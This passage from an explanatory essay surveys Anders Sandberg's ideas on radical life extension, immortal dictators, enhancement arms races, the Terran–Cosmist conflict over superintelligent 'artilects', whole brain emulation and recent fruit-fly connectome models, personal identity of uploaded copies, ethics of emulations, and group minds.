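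But the calculation values a day in the year 3900 as much as a day next week, which few people do. If people value each year 1% less than the one before, the loss falls from 73 days to about 3.5 for the ageless person, and from 2 days to about 1.4 for the other. Young people today also have the most years to lose, yet they are not known for being cautious. So ageless people would probably be somewhat more careful, especially about large risks, but they seem unlikely to all stay indoors. Sandberg thought in 2018 that a long-lived population might even benefit from being "a bit cautious and slow-moving", since it would have time.

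He used similar reasoning about experimental drugs against ageing. He called taking them when young "probably a stupid idea", but said that in his sixties he might try some of the riskier ones, because by then being alive is itself risky. By this reasoning, ageing people have the best reason to test new treatments, so a cure for ageing would leave very few people with as good a reason to test later ones.

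### Dictators who never age

If people could live indefinitely, dictators could too. Stalin had a research programme intended to make him immortal, and the economist Bryan Caplan estimated an 80% chance that he would still be ruling Russia today if it had worked. Sandberg disagreed. He told Wiblin and Harris that he had used databases of political leaders to estimate how age affects the chance of losing power. In his model, authoritarian rulers who didn't age stayed in power only about four years longer than the current average of about 12 years. He said that relatively few dictators die at home in bed, and that most are brought down by the other frightening people around them.

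The objection is about exceptional dictators, though, and this is reassuring only about typical ones. If, as a simplification, rulers had the same chance of losing power every year, about 1.6% would last 50 years with an average reign of 12 years, and about 4.4% with an average of 16. The real shares may be larger, since Sandberg found that the danger is high at first and then falls as rulers get rid of their competitors. Someone who has survived that stage and doesn't age could last a very long time. But his data come from a world in which rivals can expect a ruler to die eventually. Without that prospect they might strike sooner, which would help Sandberg's case.

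Sandberg was more worried about universities, where professors who never aged would keep getting better at academic intrigue. He suggested term limits, perhaps a maximum of a century in any one job. These might work for professors but not for dictators, who tend to abolish them.

He was less worried that old people would make society rigid. When he told his grandmother, who was 107 by the time of the interview, that he was marrying a man, she replied, "Oh, well, it's modern times."

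### Which enhancements feed an arms race

One person's longer life doesn't usually shorten anyone else's. Some enhancements, though, help a person only by putting them ahead of others. Being tall may help in basketball or dating, but if everyone grew by ten centimetres, nobody would gain anything. Resistance to infection, by contrast, remains useful when everyone has it and also protects other people.

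Suppose that two equally good candidates want a job worth 10 points to each of them. A pill costs 1 point in money and side effects, and whoever takes it beats a rival who doesn't. The first pill below does nothing else, while the second also improves the taker's life by 2 points. The table gives one candidate's average result:

| | Neither takes it | Only this candidate | Only the rival | Both |
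|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pill that only improves rank | 5 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Pill that also improves life | 5 | 11 | 0 | 6 |

Each candidate does better by taking either pill, whatever the other candidate does, so both pills will spread. But if both candidates take the first pill, they end up worse off than if neither had. It also leads to an arms race, because once the rival catches up, the advantage disappears and both need a stronger pill. Many real enhancements combine the two kinds of benefit. A better memory might help someone beat other applicants to medical school and also make them a better doctor. Military enhancements mostly provide a relative advantage, since a soldier who needs less sleep is useful mainly if the enemy still needs eight hours.

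Bostrom and colleagues describe an arms race of this kind among peacocks. Peahens prefer extravagant tails, so a peacock with a modest one is less likely to mate. Bostrom and his coauthors joke that a United Nations of peafowl might vote to make everyone trim their feathers, since the species would probably be better off without such tails.

People can make such agreements, as they do when they ban doping in sports. However, a ban on enhancements that only improve a person's rank would restrict morphological freedom, and it isn't clear that Sandberg's exception for harm to others would allow it. He usually answers worries about inequality by saying that he expects drugs and gadgets to become cheap, so poor people would not have to go without for long. That doesn't help here, because cheap pills would be harder to refuse.

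Conversely, a drug that made people more compassionate might be good for society but a disadvantage to anyone who took it when others did not, which is probably why evolution did not make people kinder. Few people may want to take it. In a survey that Sandberg cites, between 35% and 54% of students were willing to enhance abilities such as reflexes, memory and mathematics, but only 9% would enhance their kindness.

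### De Garis's war and the neo-Luddites

Danaylov raised with Sandberg a possible armed conflict between transhumanists and people who reject the technology altogether. This would differ from an arms race, in which all sides want the same thing. A month earlier, Danaylov had interviewed Hugo de Garis, the best-known prophet of a related war. Danaylov (2012) introduced that episode, *Hugo de Garis on AI*, as an interview with the author of a "doomsday book".

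De Garis expects the main political question later this century to be whether to build "artilects", machines with abilities trillions of trillions of times above the human level. According to the abstract reprinted in Future Timeline's *Are we building Gods or Terminators?* (2012), he predicts that humanity will split into three camps over this question: the Cosmists, the Terrans who oppose them, and the Cyborgs, who want to become artilects themselves by adding parts to their brains. He told Vice that a grain of sand whose atoms all did computing would outperform a human brain by "a factor of a billion or something". He thinks a baby with such a grain in its brain would no longer be human.

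The two conflicts differ in whether people can leave each other alone. Someone who dislikes implants can refuse them, and a neighbour with a magnet in his finger does them no harm. Morphological freedom lets both sides coexist in such cases, since it protects people who change their bodies and people who don't. But nobody can opt out of a world that contains artilects, so a Terran who believes they might exterminate humanity has no reason to accept this arrangement. Morphological freedom also doesn't cover de Garis's baby, because the child didn't consent and might become a threat to everyone else.

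Even so, people have so far not split neatly into the sides a war would need. The introduction to Savulescu and Bostrom's *Human Enhancement* (2008) describes an emerging political divide between transhumanists and "bioconservatives", but also various groups that try to take other positions. Another of Danaylov's guests, the inventor Steve Mann, belongs on both sides. He is known for wearing computerised eyewear, and people have called him the first cyborg, but also a Luddite, because he wants people to use fewer cars, lifts, televisions and air conditioners.

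Danaylov kept asking about the war. His notes for a later interview with the novelist Ramez Naam, which Play Podcasts reproduces, list a possible "Giga War between Terrans and Cosmists" and the militarisation of science.

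## Mind uploading and group minds

The list Danaylov published for the second interview ends with group minds and mind uploading, which are bigger changes than implants or longer lives. Sandberg had done more technical work on uploading, and researchers still use his definitions.

### From a brain to a program

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is a roadmap for the technology, written after a two-day workshop in Oxford. It distinguishes a simulation, which only has to give the same outward results as the original, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood event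 that isn't in the diary. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none.

The roadmap has three stages:

1. Scanning. Technicians preserve a brain chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, so the images have to show details of around 5 nanometres. The process destroys the brain.
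2. Translation. Software repairs distorted or missing images, follows each neuron from slice to slice, and finds the synapses, where neurons connect. It then estimates how each part behaves and puts everything in a database.
3. Simulation. A computer updates the state of every part, thousands of times a second or more, and connects the result to a body and surroundings, either virtual or robotic.

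The emulation's body can be fairly crude at first. But people deprived of sensation and movement develop mental deficits within days, so a human emulation couldn't go without a body for long. Some learned control of movement is also stored in the spinal cord, so an emulated person given a generic replacement might spend months more or less paralysed while learning to move again.

In principle, engineers could upload a mind without understanding how the brain produces thought. They would need only the brain's parts, their connections and the rules by which each part responds to its neighbours, just as someone can copy out a poem in a language they can't read. But the copyist has to know which marks on the page are letters, and the hard part with brains is knowing which details have to be copied.

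### How much detail is enough

Sandberg and Bostrom's plan depends on what they call scale separation, which means that below some level of detail, the specifics don't affect the larger behaviour. For example, a program can emulate an old computer by keeping track of its bits and ignoring the electric currents in its chips. Predicting the large swirls in a turbulent fluid, however, requires simulating the small ones too. If brains resemble turbulence in this respect, whole brain emulation won't work.

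Nobody knows where the cut-off is. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants chose one of the first three levels in this table. Two people thought a coarser model might be enough, and two thought early emulations might have to track the states of individual protein complexes.

| Level of detail | What the model tracks | Memory, in terabytes | Operations per second | Earliest year for $1 million |
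|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | When neurons fire and the state of their connections | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
| Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, currents and voltages | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
| Metabolome | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 1 million | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |
| Single molecules | The position and movement of every molecule | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 |

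The years refer to processing power. The earlier ones assume that computing gets cheaper at the rate it does for supercomputers, and the later ones at the rate for ordinary machines.

Each processing figure is the number of parts multiplied by the calculations each part needs and the number of time steps per second. For electrophysiology, that is 10¹⁵ pieces of neuron × 1,000 calculations × 10,000 steps, or 10²². For the spiking network, the roadmap's factors multiply to 10¹⁹, but it lists 10¹⁸. The discrepancy hardly matters, since a tenfold error moves the dates by only four to six years, while simulating the metabolome instead of the spiking network requires ten million times more processing.

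The most optimistic date was wrong. The first supercomputer to reach 10¹⁸ operations per second on the standard benchmark did so in 2022 and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Still, Zanichelli and colleagues report that large clusters of graphics chips have already run models approaching the size of a human brain, with very simplified neurons. The connections in these models were made up, so they don't reproduce any particular person's brain.

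### Mapped flies and "uploaded" flies

A connectome is a wiring diagram of a nervous system. Biologists published the first one, for a roundworm with 302 neurons, in 1986. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) describes one with 166,700 neurons, covering the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. Mapping it took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, even though AI did much of the tracing.

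Mammals are much further off. The largest dense map of mouse brain covers a cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons. A human sample of similar size is less than a millionth of the brain, and by 2025 people had fully checked only 104 of the sample's roughly 16,000 neurons.

The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on fish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost nearly $9 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would put a human map on the order of $100 billion.

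But a map leaves out information that an emulation needs. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength or delay, or the electrical properties of the neurons themselves. The worm is the best evidence that these omissions matter. Almost forty years after its map appeared, Zanichelli and colleagues found models that reproduced some of its behaviours, but no model of any animal that scored well on all ten of their measures. A lack of computing power can't be the reason, since Sandberg and Bostrom thought the computers of 2008 could already handle many invertebrate brains.

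Recordings from living brains could supply some of the missing information. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, though researchers have recorded about 80% of the brain in fish larvae and half the nervous system in the worm. Researchers also seldom have recordings and a wiring diagram from the same animal.

A model based mainly on wiring can nevertheless predict a surprising amount. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated a fly's brain, giving every neuron identical properties. They set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant, which they found by trial and error. The model correctly predicted how some of the circuits for feeding and grooming work.

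In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated body. Its chief executive, Andregg (2026), claimed in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that this was an upload. Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) called the fly "very much a work-in-progress". Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon who had taken part in the Oxford workshop, said he had warned the company not to announce an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*.

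A video of a digital fly walking is poor evidence that anyone has copied a fly's brain. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asked how the brain could control the body when the model seemed to have no equivalent of a spinal cord. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that two weeks after Eon's announcement, another team made a digital fly walk using a neural network based on the worm's connectome.

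The new male connectome prompted another round of demonstrations in September, including a fly that played the video game Beat Saber. Its maker admitted he had overtrained it on one track, and it made little use of what it saw. Mineault enjoyed the stunts but said bluntly that nobody had uploaded a fly.

Sandberg and Bostrom had suggested a much better test, which is to train an animal to do something, scan its brain, and see whether the emulation has kept the habit. None of the famous flies comes close to passing this test, although Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* says the first emulations of flies or fish larvae could arrive within years.

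### Could a computer do it at all?

In 2015 Danaylov interviewed the neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel, who thought mind uploading was impossible. In *The Relativistic Brain*, they argue that no Turing machine can simulate a brain. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that can carry out any calculation a digital computer can. Nicolelis and Cicurel also made 23 predictions that others could use to prove their theory wrong, according to Danaylov (2015), in *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel*.

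Nicolelis gave some of his reasons to Miles, the executive editor of Noema Magazine. Brains evolved through a long series of accidents that nobody could repeat, and he thinks people can't reverse engineer something they didn't build. Brains are also unpredictable, like the stock market, and some natural processes are not computable, meaning no step-by-step procedure can work them out.

The roadmap is seven years older than the book, but it suggests answers to all of this. The argument from evolution seems weak because a scanner would record the brain as it is without having to repeat its history, just as a photocopier can copy a letter without repeating the events that led someone to write it.

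Unpredictability isn't a great obstacle either, because the original brain is unpredictable too. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even three neurons can behave chaotically. They ask only that an emulation behave as the person might have behaved under the same random disturbances. Similarly, a weather model can't predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next year, but it can still produce a realistic year of weather.

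The serious objection is that brains may not be computable. Nicolelis is right that the famous results about Turing machines concern calculations and don't show that brains are computable. Sandberg and Bostrom list as an assumption that either brain activity is computable or the uncomputable parts make no difference to behaviour. Uncomputable functions exist in mathematics, but nobody has shown that neurons use one. Brains are also noisy, so anything uncomputable would need an effect large enough to stand out from the noise.

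Experiments might eventually settle the matter. If a complete and accurate model of a small brain kept behaving wrongly, Nicolelis and Cicurel would have a much stronger case. A simpler explanation for the failures so far is that the models lack most of the data. Nicolelis also told Miles that text composed by a computer would contain no metaphors or irony, but language models now produce plenty of both.

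### A copy beside the original

Suppose a future scanner can read a woman's brain without harming her. It copies her on Monday night. On Tuesday she goes to work as usual, while the copy wakes up in a computer.

To test whether the copy behaves like her, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a personalised Turing test, which the copy passes if people who know her can't tell which of the two is answering. The model trained on a diary might fool her friends for an evening, so they should ask about things she never wrote down. With enough patience, they could get a fairly reliable answer.

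Her friends can't find out whether the copy is conscious just by talking to it, since a good enough imitation might say all the right things and feel nothing. One argument that it would be conscious starts from replacing a brain part by part, which Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, distinguishes from scanning it. If surgeons replaced the woman's neurons one at a time with artificial ones that responded in exactly the same way, she would say throughout that nothing had changed. If her experience were fading, she would be completely wrong about her own mind while reasoning as well as ever, which is hard to believe. That seems a good argument, but it assumes that artificial neurons can do everything that matters, and a follower of Nicolelis would deny that.

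The two women have different experiences from Tuesday onwards, so they are now two people, and they can't both be the woman who existed on Monday. The original, who went to work, has the better claim to be that woman. But then a scan that destroyed her brain wouldn't have saved her, because the copy would be the same in both cases, and killing the original doesn't strengthen the copy's claim.

One response is that strict identity matters less than people think, and that the woman has two continuations. The roadmap allows for this, since it would count the copy as a success if, before the scan, it was rational for her to care about the copy's future as she cares about her own. She could ask herself on Monday how much she would pay to spare the copy a painful Wednesday, and whether she would pay more than she would to spare a twin sister.

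Sandberg and Bostrom think that even an exact physical duplicate of a brain might fail to continue the person, though it would meet all their other criteria. Better scanners therefore won't settle the question, and neither will asking the copy, who will remember being the original either way. People who hope to escape death by uploading would be relying on a philosophical view that may be wrong.

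### Suffering software and stolen minds

Whether a simulated brain is conscious will matter long before anyone can copy a human. Sandberg and Bostrom expected demand for virtual laboratory animals, which might be cheaper than real ones and avoid the ethical objections to animal testing. But a virtual mouse is only useful for testing painkillers if it responds to pain as a mouse does, which raises the question of whether it also feels pain.

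In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Sandberg proposed that researchers assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly, arguing that it is better to be needlessly kind to software than to mistreat something that can suffer. He also noted that researchers could give an emulation perfect pain relief by blocking the output of its pain system.

The rule is less demanding than it may sound, because an emulated worm would get only the consideration due to a worm. It is harder to apply to models that are only partly faithful, like the fly models of 2026. Mineault is confident that these aren't conscious, though he mentions a Reddit user who worried that people were torturing them. Mineault is probably right, but somebody will have to decide how complete a model must be before the rule applies.

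Early human emulations would be a much bigger problem because some would probably be faulty, and their owners could pause, copy or restart them without asking.

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013), Sandberg and Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, looked at the dangers to everyone else. They thought the risk would depend largely on computer security. Emulation should be comparatively safe if owners can protect their machines. But it could upset the balance between countries if computing power is easy to steal, since an attacker could run emulations on other people's computers. They tentatively favoured developing the technology in the open, but accepted that this might make things worse if computers can't be made secure.

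They also thought emulation would be safer if it came early, while computers were still slow, for much the same reason that Shulman and Sandberg preferred an early AI breakthrough. That advantage has been shrinking since, because computers have kept improving and human emulation is still far away.

### Where individuality is lost

Sandberg's fullest treatment of hive minds is the essay *We, Borg*, which he announced on a mailing list in August 1997 (Sandberg, 1997). He calls such a mind a "borganism" and thinks its character would depend largely on how much information passes between its members. He estimates that speech and body language carry between 10 and 100 bits per second. The bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain could carry about 10 billion, and he guesses that people would need a connection with roughly that capacity to become parts of one mind.

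Members of an ordinary team coordinate their actions, but they have to explain their thoughts in words, which limits the team to the speed of speech. They can also keep some thoughts to themselves. Teams often do better than individuals on problems they can divide up. On simple problems they can't divide, they do no better than their best member, who often holds back to avoid dominating the discussion. Improving how teams work is a form of collective enhancement that lets members keep their individuality.

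Nicolelis may reject uploading, but he has connected monkeys' brains so that the animals could carry out tasks together, and he thinks a similar "brain net" could one day include people. With a good enough link, members could share the thinking behind a decision as well as the decision. Sandberg expected the borders between their minds to fade gradually. Members could still have their own memories, values and personalities, and perhaps disconnect, though they might not understand afterwards what they had been thinking together.

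In a fully merged mind, the brains would form a single network and depend on each other for much of their thinking, so they might no longer be able to leave. Such a mind could seem as cold as the Borg even if it had a rich emotional life, because its members would have no reason to smile at each other.

Some members of a group mind could be closer to each other than to the rest. Connecting each of 1,024 people directly to everyone else takes 523,776 links. Sandberg also describes a network in which each person has only ten links, for a total of 5,120, and a message can still reach anyone in ten steps or fewer. A large group mind would therefore probably have some members who had almost merged and others who were little more than colleagues.

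Sandberg treats the loss of individuality as a matter of degree. Whether a member of a group remains an individual seems to depend less on whether they could function alone than on whether they can reach a decision the others don't share and act on it. When surgeons cut the connection between the halves of a brain, the two sides can sometimes act independently and even come into conflict, yet few people would say that an intact brain contains two individuals. Someone on a team can still make and act on their own decision, and so can someone with a linked brain who can keep some thoughts private or switch off the link, but in a merged mind there may be nobody who could refuse.

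Group minds create a problem for morphological freedom. That principle would presumably allow adults to join one, but someone who merges completely may no longer exist as a person who could decide to leave.

Group minds would also have practical reasons to preserve some independence among their members. Bad ideas could spread through them quickly, and a group that suppresses dissent tends to lose touch with reality. Sandberg thought a close link between members might help, because they could examine each other's reasoning directly. He also suggested building a group mind from copies of one uploaded person, since the copies would start out with the same goals. He warned, though, that some people's copies might not get along. The copies would also share the original's blind spots.

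Sandberg expected somebody would eventually build a group mind, because it would be useful in some situations. He doubted it would replace every other way of living, since single-celled organisms still far outnumber the animals and plants whose cells joined together.
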